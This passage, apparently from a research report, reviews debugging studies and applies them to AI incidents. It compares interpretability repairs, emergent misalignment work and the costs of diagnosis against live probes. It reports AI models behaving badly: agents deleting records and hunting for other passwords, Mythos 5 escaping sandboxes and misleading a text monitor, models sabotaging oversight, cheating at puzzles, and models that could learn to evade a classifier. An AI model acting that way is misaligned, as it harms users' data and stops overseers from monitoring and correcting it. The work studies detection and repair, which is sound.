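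The experiment may exaggerate the benefit somewhat, since neither group could edit the program. Programmers often debug by changing something and running the program again, and the group without the Whyline was probably hindered more by being unable to do this. But earlier versions also sped up debugging. Ko and Myers (2004) found that a Whyline for Alice, a 3D animation system, cut debugging time by nearly a factor of eight. In a later evaluation, Ko and Myers (2008) found that novices with the Whyline were twice as fast on one task as experts without it.

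The programmer can supply the missing information about what a program should do. In *Enlightened Debugging*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2018) presented Enlighten, a tool that combined a ranked list with questions about whether a particular function had returned the right result for its inputs. It used each answer to narrow the search. De Souza and colleagues report that all 24 participants found the faults with Enlighten, that some failed without it, and that it made them faster.

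The Whyline can follow a cause through a program because each recorded value came from a specific earlier instruction. Interpretability tools don't yet provide such a reliable trail. In the CHIVE tests, NLA descriptions hardly ever linked a cause to its effect, so they are closer to a ranked list than to the Whyline.

### Good and bad suggestions

A tool can go further and propose a patch, which is a change to the code meant to fix the bug. Tao, Kim and colleagues (2014), in *Automatically Generated Patches as Debugging Aids*, asked 95 people (graduate students, professional engineers and workers from an online marketplace) to fix five real bugs. For each bug they received one of three hints: the name of the faulty function, a good patch written by a program, or a bad one. Both kinds of patch passed all the available tests. In an earlier survey, 85 developers and students had judged which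 patch for each bug was more acceptable.

| Hint | Correct repairs | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the faulty function | 48% | 17.3 minutes |
| Good patch | 71% | 14.7 minutes |
| Bad patch | 33% | 16.3 minutes |

The good patches made people more accurate but not significantly faster. A study that measured only time would have missed the benefit.

Good patches helped most with the hardest bug, which came from a missing condition five lines above the point where the program crashed. With the good patch, 70% of the submitted repairs were correct. Nobody who had the function name or the bad patch repaired it correctly. For the easiest bug, people did best with just the function name.

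Participants did worse with bad patches than with the function name alone, although the difference was no longer statistically significant after Tao and colleagues controlled for who the participants were and which bug they were fixing. One bad patch deleted all the instructions inside a loop, which stopped the crash but also stopped the loop from doing its job. The patch passed the tests, so participants had to understand what the code was for to see that the patch was wrong.

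A wrong diagnosis of an AI incident could mislead people in the same way. If an investigator wrongly tells the booking firm that its agent confused two databases, the firm may relabel them, see a few simulated cleanups go well, and leave the real cause unfixed.

### The same warnings at a different time

Facebook found that the timing of a tool's reports could matter more than their accuracy. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano, Fähndrich and colleagues, 2019) describes Infer, which looks for bugs in a program's code without running it. At first Infer checked the whole Android code base every night. The Infer team reviewed the results and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers who seemed best placed to fix them. The developers fixed almost none, even though the team thought fewer than 20% of the reports were false alarms.

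The team then had Infer check each code change when a developer submitted it for review, and post its warnings as comments alongside those of human reviewers. Developers fixed more than 70% of the issues it reported. The analysis and its false alarm rate had not changed.

Facebook's developers gave two reasons. A report about old code forces them to put aside their current work and recall a different problem, while a comment during review concerns code they already have in mind. The nightly reports also often reached the wrong person, since whoever wrote the code might have moved to another project or left the company.

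This wasn't a controlled experiment, and moving to code review changed more than the timing. Infer's comments normally covered only problems that the change had introduced, and they went to the change's author, who had to deal with the review before finishing the work. Any of these differences could explain part of the rise, but all of them depend on catching the problem early.

Late reports can still be useful if someone is assigned to read them. Facebook's security engineers use another tool, Zoncolan, outside code review to search the whole code base for every instance of a given vulnerability, and can then assign the serious cases to a product team. Zoncolan detected 43.3% of the company's severe security bugs, more than either manual security reviews or reports from outside researchers.

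Facebook's *Fix Fast* (2021) reports that a fault takes minutes to fix if a tool detects it while an engineer is writing the code, hours if it is detected during review, and can take days after release. Some of this gap may arise because faults that survive until release are harder to fix. But some of the delay is clearly organizational. When a task passed through three or more people before somebody fixed it, nearly half of the total time was spent finding the right person. Facebook added a button that engineers can press when a task isn't theirs, and the software then suggests somebody else.

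These results favor early signals if the person who receives them can act on them. At the booking firm, a developer who sees an alarm before the delete command runs can refuse permission and correct the instructions while the task is still fresh. But the developer can't retrain the model, so if the cause lies in training, the alarm has to reach the right team at the vendor, and a probe score alone may not give that team enough information to fix the problem.

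### Fault locations for AI coding agents

Language models now do much of this debugging, so it matters whether they benefit from fault locations too. An early comparison comes from SWE-bench, a set of real software issues that Jimenez and colleagues published in 2023. Claude 2 resolved 1.96% of the issues when a text search chose which files to show it, and 4.8% when it was shown the files that human programmers had changed in their own fix. Having the right files more than doubled its success rate, but it still failed to resolve about 95% of the issues.

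Coding agents have since become far better at searching and repairing. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, a 2025 study of three such agents on SWE-bench, found that they identified the right files in 72 to 81% of failed repairs. Naming the file would have added no information in most of those failures. A tool that named the exact function or explained the fault might still have helped, as the good patches helped Tao and colleagues' participants with the hardest bug.

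All of these faults are in ordinary code, where an agent or a person can read the suspicious line and edit it, so locating them is a different problem from locating a fault inside a neural network.

### Which agent failed, and when?

When several AI agents work together on a task and fail, an engineer first has to find out which one went wrong. In the 2025 paper *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues call this automated failure attribution. They collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems and had people label the agent responsible and the decisive step. The decisive step is the earliest one that, if corrected, would have made the task succeed.

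They then asked language models to find the same agent and step from the log. The models either read the whole log at once, went through it one step at a time until they found the error, or repeatedly decided which half of the log contained the error. The best method for finding the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best method for finding the step 14.2% of the time. Some methods did worse than guessing. Reading the whole log worked better for finding the agent, while going step by step worked better for finding the step.

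Newer models would probably do better. An exact match may also be a stricter test than an engineer needs, since Parnin and Orso's students got help from a line near the fault. But the study measures only how well the models agree with the labels, so it doesn't show whether their answers lead to better repairs. A tool that names the wrong step six times out of seven could mislead an engineer, much as the bad patches did.

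Following the definition of a decisive step, investigators can also check a suspected step by correcting it and resampling from there. The booking firm, for example, might go back to the password search and have the agent report the failed login instead. If the records then survive in nearly every rerun, the firm has good evidence that the search was decisive and that a rule against using other passwords would help, though it still won't know why the agent looked for another password.

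### When a signal is likely to help

The experiments point to several conditions, which also apply to evidence from a model's activations:

- The search has to be a large part of the work. Xia and colleagues' programmers saved time in large, unfamiliar projects, while Xie and colleagues' participants saved none in programs they could read in full. A long agent transcript is more like the large projects.
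- The right place has to come near the top. Most of Xia and colleagues' programmers stopped following the order of the list after five lines, so an investigator with fifty active SAE features may never get to the one that matters.
- People need a way to get from the location to an explanation. Ko and Myers' participants could trace an output back through the operations that produced it, and even they struggled when they didn't know what the code was meant to do.
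- The suggestion has to be right, or at least easy to check. Tao and colleagues' participants made more correct repairs with good patches and fewer with bad ones that passed the same tests.
- The signal has to reach someone who can still act on it. At Facebook, as Distefano and colleagues report, developers ignored Infer's warnings in a nightly list and fixed most of them during code review.

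## Does locating a fault inside a model help to repair it?

An investigator might find the layer where the booking agent's activations distinguish a live database from a test copy and still not know what to change, because a language model has no faulty line of code to rewrite.

### Detecting, causing and changing

If a probe can detect from the agent's activations whether the database is live, the activations contain that information, but the agent may not use it when deciding whether to delete. Even if the agent does use it, an engineer may be unable to change the decision without breaking something else. Engineers therefore need separate tests for whether the information is present, whether the agent uses it, and whether they can change the decision safely.

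Activation patching tests for a cause. The investigator runs the model on two prompts, one with a configuration file that labels the database as live and one with a file that labels it as a test copy. They copy the activation at one layer and token from the "live" run into the "test" run and let the later layers compute as usual. The effect of the patch is

P(agent stops | "test" prompt with patch) − P(agent stops | "test" prompt).

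If this is large, the copied activation carries something that affects the decision.

Steering changes behavior while the model runs, by adding a fixed vector to its activations:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*.

The vector *v* is often the average activation on examples that show a behavior minus the average on examples that don't, and α sets the strength. Steering doesn't change the weights, so engineers can switch it off at once. But *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists several problems found in earlier work. Strong steering makes the text worse, and even moderate steering can lower the score on a general knowledge test by a couple of points. The effect often disappears when someone rewords the prompt, and on some inputs steering shifts the model's behavior in the wrong direction.

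A weight edit is permanent. One common form, which *Scalpel and Brush* (2026) describes, adds a simple term to a single matrix of weights:

*W*′ = *W* + *uk*ᵀ.

For an input *x*, the edit adds (*k*·*x*)*u* to the matrix's output, so it acts like a steering vector *u* that applies only when the input resembles *k*.

### Where a fact is and where to edit it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea that an engineer should edit the place where a model stores a fault, using simple facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters.

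The researchers located each fact by causal tracing, a form of activation patching. In one example, the model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the next word in a sentence about the city where the Space Needle stands. Adding random noise to the tokens for "Space Needle" cut this to 0.001. They then restored the original activations a few layers at a time to see which ones raised the probability again.

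An editing method called ROME used tracing results, averaged over many facts, to choose layer 6 of GPT-J as the place to edit. Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts individually and found that many seemed to be stored elsewhere, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. They also found a slightly negative correlation (−0.13) between the tracing effect at layer 6 and the success of the edit, although ROME should have worked best on the facts that tracing placed near that layer.

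The choice of edit layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Hase and colleagues also tested other kinds of edit, including erasing and strengthening facts, but tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2%.

One reason may be that ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for location to explain. However, the result also held for other measures, such as whether an edit damaged similar facts. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute, so causal tracing may correctly locate a fact without showing which layer to edit.

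A successful repair at some location is also little evidence that the fault was there. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) used probes to find 16 attention heads, small components of a model, that seemed to represent truthfulness. A simple steering method made the model more truthful when applied to these heads and had much less effect when applied to random ones. But when Wang and Veitch trained the best possible edit for each set, random heads often worked just as well. For five of the 24 individual heads they sampled, editing that head alone matched retraining across the whole model. None of the five had stood out in the probe results.

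Tracing does sometimes point to the right layers to edit. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared tracing with editing in two models that generate text differently from GPT-J. The correlation between tracing and editing results across layers was 0.98 in one model and 0.33 in the other. An engineer would have to try the edits to learn which kind of model they had, which would make the tracing unnecessary.

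### Does a deleted fact stay deleted?

In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested whether location matters when removing knowledge rather than overwriting it. They taught models facts about invented authors while letting only a random tenth of certain weights change, then tried to remove the facts by changing either those weights or an equal number elsewhere. With four removal methods and two models, changing the weights that had learned the facts gave no significantly better balance between forgetting them and keeping everything else.

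In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) reached a more favorable conclusion. They also put invented people's personal details into known weights, then tested how precisely existing removal methods targeted those weights. The best method scored 0.515, where 0.5 is chance, while a method given the location scored 0.915. They then trained the models on other personal data and asked again for the deleted email addresses. The models edited using the known location leaked the fewest. For phone and driver's license numbers, the best method without the location prevented leaks equally well.

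Lee and colleagues tested whether the model had forgotten information, while Boglioni and colleagues also tested whether the information came back. A repair in the wrong place may work at first but be easier to undo. But Lee and colleagues made the cleaner comparison, because they applied the same method in the right and wrong places, while Boglioni and colleagues compared different methods. In both studies, the researchers had confined the knowledge to chosen weights, which ordinary training doesn't do.

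How researchers locate a fault may also affect the repair. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2025) reports stark differences between edits depending on how the components were chosen. The paper distinguishes the stage where a model looks up a fact from the later stage where it extracts the answer. If an edit blocks only the extraction, the fact remains in the activations and an attacker may find another way to get it out.

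Even a precise edit can cause collateral damage if the model uses the same internal structure for other things. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) kept the data and removal methods fixed and changed only the model. Models whose knowledge was stored more separately lost less of what they were supposed to retain.

### Four hundred patients

These experiments concern facts, but most incidents involve bad decisions. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether engineers can correct a model's bad decision when its activations already contain the information needed for a good one. The researchers wrote or collected 400 short patient cases, of which 144 described a hazard, such as an overdose or a dangerous drug interaction. Qwen2.5-7B flagged 65 of the 144. A probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless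 cases with an AUROC of 0.982.

Basu and colleagues then tried four methods of making models act on such information. Three changed Qwen's activations. The fourth used Steerling-8B, a model that passes its computation through 33,732 labeled concepts, which users can turn up or down.

| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Concept steering (Steerling-8B) | 17 of 85 (20%) | 25 of 47 (53%) |
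| Random concepts, as a control | 26 of 85 (31%) | 29 of 47 (62%) |
| SAE features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Activation patching, standard strength | 6 of 79 (8%) | 6 of 65 (9%) |
| Activation patching, high strength | 16 of 79 (20%) | 5 of 65 (8%) |
| Truthfulness vector, standard strength | 5 of 79 (6%) | 5 of 65 (8%) |
| Truthfulness vector, high strength | 19 of 79 (24%) | 4 of 65 (6%) |

Concept steering did no better than changing concepts at random. Its best setting turned the hazard concepts off, so the corrections probably came from disturbing the model and not from anything to do with hazards. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) had 3,695 features associated with hazards, but raising the top 20 changed no decisions. A better SAE might do more, because this one was trained on only about 63,000 tokens and had about 1,455 features active at a time, which made it a poor one.

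The last two methods are nearly the same, since both add the average difference between detected and missed hazards to Qwen's activations, at neighboring layers. At high strength they corrected more cases than they made wrong. But Basu and colleagues calculated the difference from the same hazard cases they tested it on, which probably makes the results look better than they should, and the comparison doesn't count harmless cases that became false alarms.

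The probe's score is also less impressive than it looks. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazard cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real patient messages. A detector that recognized only which set a case came from would have an AUROC of about 0.83. The program that classified Qwen's answers also missed some warnings, and with a better one, Qwen's recall was 73% instead of 45%.

The study therefore provides little evidence about the size of the gap between what the model represents and what it does. It provides better evidence that a good probe doesn't automatically lead to a good repair. Basu and colleagues suggest using the probe as a separate monitor that sends doubtful cases to a person, which would require only detection.

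### A toxic persona

OpenAI has had more success with a fault that affects a model's whole character. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, or of bad advice on a single subject such as car maintenance. The resulting models also gave malicious answers on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. For example, when asked how to make money quickly, one model suggested selling counterfeit goods.

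Wang and colleagues ran an SAE with 2.1 million features on the model before and after this training. They took the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most and steered with each. The feature with the strongest effect, which they named the toxic persona, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed the misalignment in the retrained models. This is good evidence that the feature is a cause of the misalignment, although the researchers allowed up to 10% of the steered answers to be incoherent, which would be far too many for a product.

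The most effective repair was further training, which didn't use the feature that explained the fault. Wang and colleagues trained the insecure-code model on just 120 examples of secure code, and its rate of misaligned answers fell from 17.7% to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice instead cut the rate to 0.5%. Anyone who knew about the bad code could have tried this training without an SAE.

Locating a fault may be more useful for checking a repair than for making one. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, the feature was clearly more active, although the test for misalignment still detected none. With insecure code, the test detected mild misalignment only once 75% of the examples were bad. The feature was also more active in a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on programming tests. That model scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but on another test it sabotaged oversight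 in 45.7% of cases, compared with 22.9% for a version trained on honest solutions.

Such a check would be valuable because behavioral tests can miss a fault that remains after a repair. *Conditional misalignment* examined three remedies for emergent misalignment, including later training on good examples. After each remedy, models could pass standard tests but become broadly misaligned again when a prompt resembled the bad training data. Nobody has yet shown that the toxic persona feature would reveal these cases.

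Comparing a model before and after training also has a weakness, since the features that change most need not be the ones that cause the bad behavior. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, used a single faulty model instead. They collected good and bad answers to the same prompts and estimated how much each feature had favored the bad one. If *L* is the model's loss on an answer (low when the answer is likely), *g* the gradient of *L*, *a* the activation, *ā* its average over many prompts and *d* the feature's direction, the estimate is

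−(*g*·*d*)((*a* − *ā*)·*d*).

The first factor measures how strongly the feature affects the answer, and the second measures how active the feature is compared with normal. One calculation covers all the features, so only the most promising need a steering test. This is closer to a real investigation, where there may be no version of the model without the fault to use for comparison.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing applied the method to a model with emergent misalignment and to another that endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't. The same feature, associated with provocative and extreme language, ranked highest for both models. Steering other models with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. This confirmed that the feature was a cause, but the researchers didn't use it to make a lasting repair or measure side effects on ordinary tasks.

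In one case, researchers chose the repair based on what they found inside the model. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined features that had become less active after the training that made the models misaligned. One of them is normally most active where the assistant's answer begins. Increasing its activity reduced misaligned and incoherent answers to below 1% each in every misaligned model tested. All the other features that reduced misalignment made the models less coherent.

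Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their investigation was relatively easy. They already knew what the bad behavior was, could reproduce it easily and had a copy of the model from just before a short period of training. Investigators of the deleted hotel records might have none of these advantages.

### From activations to training data

Interpretability can also help developers choose which training data to remove. Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (2025) describes a method for traits named in advance, such as malice, flattery or making things up. Researchers prompt a model to show the trait and then to avoid it, and take the average difference in activations as the trait's vector. Before training, they can flag examples that would push a model along that vector. This internal finding leads directly to a repair, which is to drop the flagged data or counteract its effect during training.

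*Probe-Based Data Attribution*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, tested a similar approach on a fault that nobody had planted. While OLMo 2 7B, an open model, was being trained to prefer some answers to others, it began complying with harmful requests that it had previously refused. Goodfire used probes to find the responsible examples, removed them and retrained the model, which then complied much less often. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing 30,000 examples cut the behavior by 63%.

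Blank and colleagues tried the same method on a different fault, and it failed. OLMo 3 7B often abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, and preference training had raised the rate at which it did so from 12% to 32%. Removing as many as 60,000 of the roughly 260,000 training examples had little effect. None of the examples showed the model giving in to a user, so there was nothing obvious to remove.

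The cause was the choice of models that wrote the examples. For half of the data, a large model wrote all the preferred answers and a small one wrote all the rejected ones. The large model gave in to users 22.5 times as often, and OLMo learned this along with everything else that distinguished the two. When Blank and colleagues trained only on this half, the rate was 35%, and it fell to 0.6% when they swapped the preferred and rejected answers. They found the cause by changing the training and measuring the result, without reading activations. Swapping the answers isn't a practical repair because it teaches the model to prefer worse ones, but drawing the preferred answers from a mixture of models raised the rate much less.

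Other results suggest that narrow faults are easier to trace. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used SAE features to search another open training set and found that math problems in a special format taught a model to say "I hope it is correct". For broad behaviors, *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* found that removing examples chosen by probes, other activation methods or a language model often did worse than removing examples at random. However, in tests on making a model less "evil", *Concept Influence* got the best results of four attribution methods by using interpretability. Engineers can't yet rely on any of these methods without retraining a model to check.

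### Choosing a repair

The repairs differ in how quickly they take effect and how much an engineer has to know before making them. The times below are rough estimates for a company that controls the model. A customer such as the booking firm can normally use only the first two repairs.

| Repair | Time | Main side effects | Diagnosis needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the prompt | Minutes to hours | May stop working in long runs or new situations | What the model misunderstood or overlooked |
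| Filter outputs or restrict permissions | Hours to days | Blocks some harmless actions | What the harmful action looks like |
| Steer activations | Days, if a suitable vector exists | Worse text, and new errors in cases the model got right | A direction that affects the behavior |
| Edit weights | Days | Damage to related knowledge, and deleted facts may return | The exact fact or behavior, and a place where edits work |
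| Train briefly on good examples | Days | Fault may survive behind a trigger | What good behavior looks like |
| Remove data and retrain | Weeks to months | High cost, and loss of useful data | Which data caused the fault |

Repairs can also be combined. The booking firm could take away the live password today while the vendor spends a month looking for the cause in training. Of the repairs, steering and weight editing depend most on internal evidence and have the weakest record as lasting fixes.

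### When the cause doesn't matter

A team can skip the diagnosis if one repair, such as taking away the agent's live password, works for every plausible cause. But a reckless agent might still do other damage with its remaining permissions.

The team can also repair the model without finding an internal cause if it can easily reproduce the failure. It can try several repairs and keep the one that works, much as Anthropic compared two branches of Mythos 5's training. If there are four equally likely causes, each with its own repair, trying the repairs in random order takes 2.5 attempts on average, and a perfect diagnosis reduces this to one. Saving 1.5 attempts matters little if each attempt is a new prompt and an hour of tests. But if each attempt means retraining a large model, the diagnosis could save months, and even an imperfect lead from activations may be worth following.

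Trial and error works badly when the team can't tell whether a repair succeeded. The failure may be too rare to reproduce, appear only after a trigger nobody has thought of, or disappear whenever the model detects a test. Engineers then have the most reason to look inside the model both before and after the repair. If the internal pattern that accompanied the failure is still there, good test results may be misleading. The pattern's absence doesn't prove that the repair worked, because the same behavior can return through a different part of the model.

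## How should effort be divided between investigation and live monitoring?

A fault keeps causing harm until somebody repairs it. Faster diagnosis leads to an earlier repair, and a live monitor stops some of the incidents that would happen before then. One way to compare the two is to count the incidents each prevents beyond those that transcripts, resampling and text monitors would have prevented, and then weigh that number against its cost.

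### Counting incidents

Suppose a hypothetical vendor's coding agents delete customers' records twice a day despite its text monitor, and the vendor takes 20 days to fix the fault, so 40 incidents occur. Diagnosis takes 5 days, and building, testing and releasing the fix takes the rest. If reading activations halves the diagnosis time, the fix arrives 2.5 days sooner and prevents 5 incidents. A probe that stops 30% of the deletions prevents 12.

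Faster diagnosis becomes more valuable than the probe if diagnosis takes up most of the 20 days. If it takes 15 days, halving that time prevents 15 incidents, while the probe still prevents 12.

Let *r* be the number of incidents per day, *h* the harm from each, *T* the days until the repair and *D* the days of diagnosis. If a tool saves a share *s* of the diagnosis time and a probe stops a share *q* of the incidents, then

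value of faster diagnosis = *r* × *s* × *D* × *h* − cost of the tool,

value of the probe = *r* × *q* × *T* × *h* − cost of the probe.

Ignoring costs, faster diagnosis is worth more when *D*/*T* is greater than *q*/*s*. Here *q*/*s* is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, so diagnosis would have to take more than 12 of the 20 days. The number of incidents per day and the harm from each don't affect this comparison, but they do affect whether either purchase is worth its cost.

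In the first case, a vendor that buys both prevents 15.5 incidents rather than 17 (5 plus 12), because the probe would have stopped 1.5 of the 5 incidents that the earlier repair avoids.

Halving the diagnosis time is a generous assumption. Anthropic's diagnosis of the Claude break-ins relied mainly on other methods, and studies of diagnostic tools rarely measure time. If using activations shortened a five-day diagnosis by only 10%, it would prevent one incident. The probe's 30% may also be generous, because it counts only deletions that the text monitor misses.

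### Changing the assumptions

Some harm happens only once, and even fast diagnosis can't prevent the first incident. PocketOS, for example, lost its database in nine seconds. If such an incident would cost $1 million and can't be undone, a probe with a 30% chance of stopping it is worth $300,000 before costs. The probe's advantage over faster diagnosis is smaller when the risk is spread across many deletions. If each of the 40 deletions has a 1% chance of destroying something irreplaceable, the chance of at least one such loss is 33%. Faster diagnosis cuts it to 30% and the probe cuts it to about 25%, so the probe still ranks first, as in the original example.

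Suppose the vendor also gets one diagnosis in five wrong, finds out only when the repair fails, and then succeeds on the second attempt. The expected number of incidents rises from 40 to 48. Halving the diagnosis time reduces it to 42, while getting every diagnosis right with no time saved reduces it to 40, so in this example accuracy prevents more incidents than speed. But a tool that halves the time and doubles the error rate to 40% leads to 49 incidents, one more than having no tool. A tool could plausibly increase errors, since NLA descriptions made one model's predictions much worse in the CHIVE tests.

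False alarms reduce the probe's value. Suppose the vendor's agents run 100,000 harmless tasks a day and the probe interrupts 0.1% of them, or 100 a day. If each prevented deletion saves $10,000, the 12 that the probe prevents are worth $120,000. It raises 2,000 false alarms over the 20 days, so it breaks even if each one costs $60. But the probe has to run all year, because nobody knows when a fault will appear. If this is the year's only fault, the probe raises 36,500 false alarms, and the break-even cost falls to about $3.30 each. Sending its alarms to a second monitor before interrupting anyone would help a lot. Diagnostic tools cost little when there is nothing to diagnose, although the vendor still has to keep transcripts and old versions of its models.

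The probe does not help with a fault outside its target. If the vendor gives a probability *k* that the probe covers the next fault, the probe prevents 12*k* incidents on average. That is more than the 5 that faster diagnosis prevents only if *k* is above about 42%. The 2026 break-ins show how easily a developer can overlook a type of failure. Anthropic writes that it had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its scope.

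A fault that nobody is looking for can also continue for a long time before the repair starts. Nobody discovered the January break-in until August. At two incidents a day, a fault that went undetected for seven months would add more than 400 incidents, ten times as many as during the repair. Neither faster diagnosis nor a probe for something else would prevent them. A broad offline text monitor might, and it would be easier to adapt to new kinds of failure.

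Once somebody discovers the fault, the vendor can train a probe for it without waiting for the diagnosis, because training requires only examples of the bad action. If training takes five days, the probe covers the remaining 15 days and prevents 9 incidents.

### Stopping the system

In the example, the agents keep running while the vendor works on the fault. Anthropic instead stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on July 23, the day its review began. From then on, slow diagnosis delayed its testing but caused no more break-ins.

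A live monitor can be valuable because it lets work resume before anyone fully understands the fault. By August 31, Anthropic had restarted its internal and external cybersecurity evaluations with new safeguards, including a monitor for escape attempts, stronger isolation for high-risk internal tests and stricter rules for outside partners. It published its full assessment on September 9, 48 days after the review began. Anthropic already had a preliminary diagnosis when it restarted the evaluations, so the monitor didn't entirely replace the investigation. The stronger isolation may also have mattered more than the monitor.

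Pausing a model is harder for a vendor whose customers depend on it every day. The vendor might instead remove the agents' permission to delete records, which ends this particular harm without a diagnosis or a probe. Both interpretability tools are then much less valuable, and the main drawback of a slow diagnosis is that customers have to delete records themselves for longer.

### From alarms to investigations

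*If we had a misalignment warning shot* proposes sending only the most suspicious flagged incidents to investigators, who may be people or AI agents. The quality of the alarms therefore affects how much the investigators can learn. Suppose investigators can examine five cases a day in the earlier example of a service with 10 million daily requests. They find a harmful case about once every 22 days if they choose at random from the probe's alarms, but more than two a day if they choose from the alarms that remain after the second monitor. Money spent on a better monitor may therefore do more for investigations than money spent on a better diagnostic tool.

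Investigators who look only at alarms won't find out what the monitor misses. Anthropic found the four break-ins by searching old transcripts, not by following up on an alarm. A developer should probably reserve some investigators' time for transcripts that no monitor has flagged.

An investigation can also measure how often a behavior occurs and under what conditions. The forensics post describes Gemini 3.5 Flash cheating at puzzles so persistently that changing the prompt hardly reduced it. When the researchers had it play against a human, most of the cheating disappeared. A developer with that result would know to watch automated puzzle tasks more closely than games with people.

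### From investigations to new monitors

The monitor for escape attempts is the closest documented case of an investigation leading to a live detector. Anthropic built it within 39 days of starting its review. It targets what happened in the incidents, flagging a model that aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape, or unexpectedly gets internet access. Anthropic calls it a classifier, which could mean a text monitor or an activation probe.

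Anthropic then built a similar classifier for some of its reinforcement learning environments, but had to modify the design to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. If every flagged episode earned a low reward, for example, the model might learn to escape without triggering the flag. A developer who turns an investigation's findings into a training signal can therefore make the monitor ineffective.

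The investigation also showed that Mythos 5's reasoning had misled the offline text monitor. In response, Anthropic added another offline classifier to its internal traffic, with instructions aimed at incidents like these. This change depended on the diagnosis more than the escape monitor did, because finding the offline monitor's weakness required replaying the transcript, while knowing that the models had reached the internet was enough to choose the escape monitor's target.

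A new probe would need labeled examples as well as a target, and a few incidents supply very few examples. The four break-ins involved seven runs, whereas Kramár and colleagues trained on about 3,200 examples and Alfano and colleagues on about a million chunks. Investigators produce more examples when they resample. Anthropic's reruns of the Opus 4.7 incident included versions with and without a notice that access wasn't permitted. In such pairs the hacking stays the same and only the permission changes, a distinction the cyber probes hadn't been trained to make. But reruns from one transcript aren't independent cases, so a probe trained on hundreds of them might learn the details of that company's website.

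Investigations can also show that a monitor is running in too few places. Anthropic simulated ordinary software engineering, data engineering and system administration tasks that a model couldn't finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox (the isolated environment it runs in). Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. A developer who monitored only hacking exercises would therefore miss some of this behavior. Anthropic now includes these tests in its pre-release checks, so they can catch a fault before customers are exposed to it.

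### Four views of what interpretability is for

The forensics post presents investigation as a way to decide what to do next, including how much to spend on monitoring, rather than as a rival to monitoring. Evidence that a model knowingly subverted its oversight could persuade a company to accept a monitoring scheme that makes the model less useful, or to give its safety team more staff and computing power. According to the post, this should work for powerful AI systems but not for superintelligence. Its case for investigation doesn't depend much on activations. It notes that much interpretability research has studied single steps of computation or single reasoning traces, which are far simpler than a long agent run.

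Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, writing in a personal capacity, argues for interpretability as one layer of defense among several. Nanda once thought it offered a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, but now doubts that any current line of research will provide them for superintelligence. In Nanda's view, probes make a good first layer because they take little compute and can trigger more compute-intensive checks when they fire. Slower tools can help debug strange behavior by suggesting explanations that researchers then verify in other ways. Nanda also thinks that reading the chain of thought is probably an easier way to make early progress, and that interpretability is better at finding evidence of misalignment than at proving there is none.

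A monitor can be useful even if it is less accurate than the others, as long as it makes different mistakes. Suppose a text monitor misses 20% of harmful actions and a probe misses 40%. If their misses are independent, the two together miss 8%.

Amodei has higher hopes for diagnosis and wants a "brain scan" that would probably find a wide range of problems, such as tendencies to deceive or seek power, which a model might hide in conversation. In 2025 he bet strongly that interpretability would reach this point within five to ten years, and gave Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. He acknowledged that there was far to go, as researchers had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet but thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts.

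Such a scan would run before release, so it would fit neither half of the example's budget. If it found the fault and the vendor fixed it in time, it would prevent all 40 incidents. A scan that did this for 30% of faults would match the probe. This is a stronger argument for diagnosis than saving a few days after an incident, but it depends on a tool that doesn't exist yet. Anthropic's audit before the release of Mythos 5 gave no warning of misalignment as severe as the PyPI incident.

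The probes that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI already use are practical because they take little compute to run. The case for them is strongest for problems that developers can name in advance and collect many examples of, such as requests for help with cyberattacks. Amodei and the forensics post focus more on models whose motives nobody has identified. People who expect different failures can therefore agree about how well the tools work and still recommend different budgets.

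### What the law asks for, and when

A developer may also have to report an incident before investigators know its cause. Amodei argued that it was too early for governments to require companies to scan their models, and none of the three sets of rules below requires this.

| Rules | First report due | Analysis of the cause |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days after discovery | Not required |
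| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that an incident occurred | Not required so far |
| EU code of practice | 2 to 15 days after the developer learns its model was involved, depending on the harm | Required in the final report, up to 60 days after the incident is resolved |

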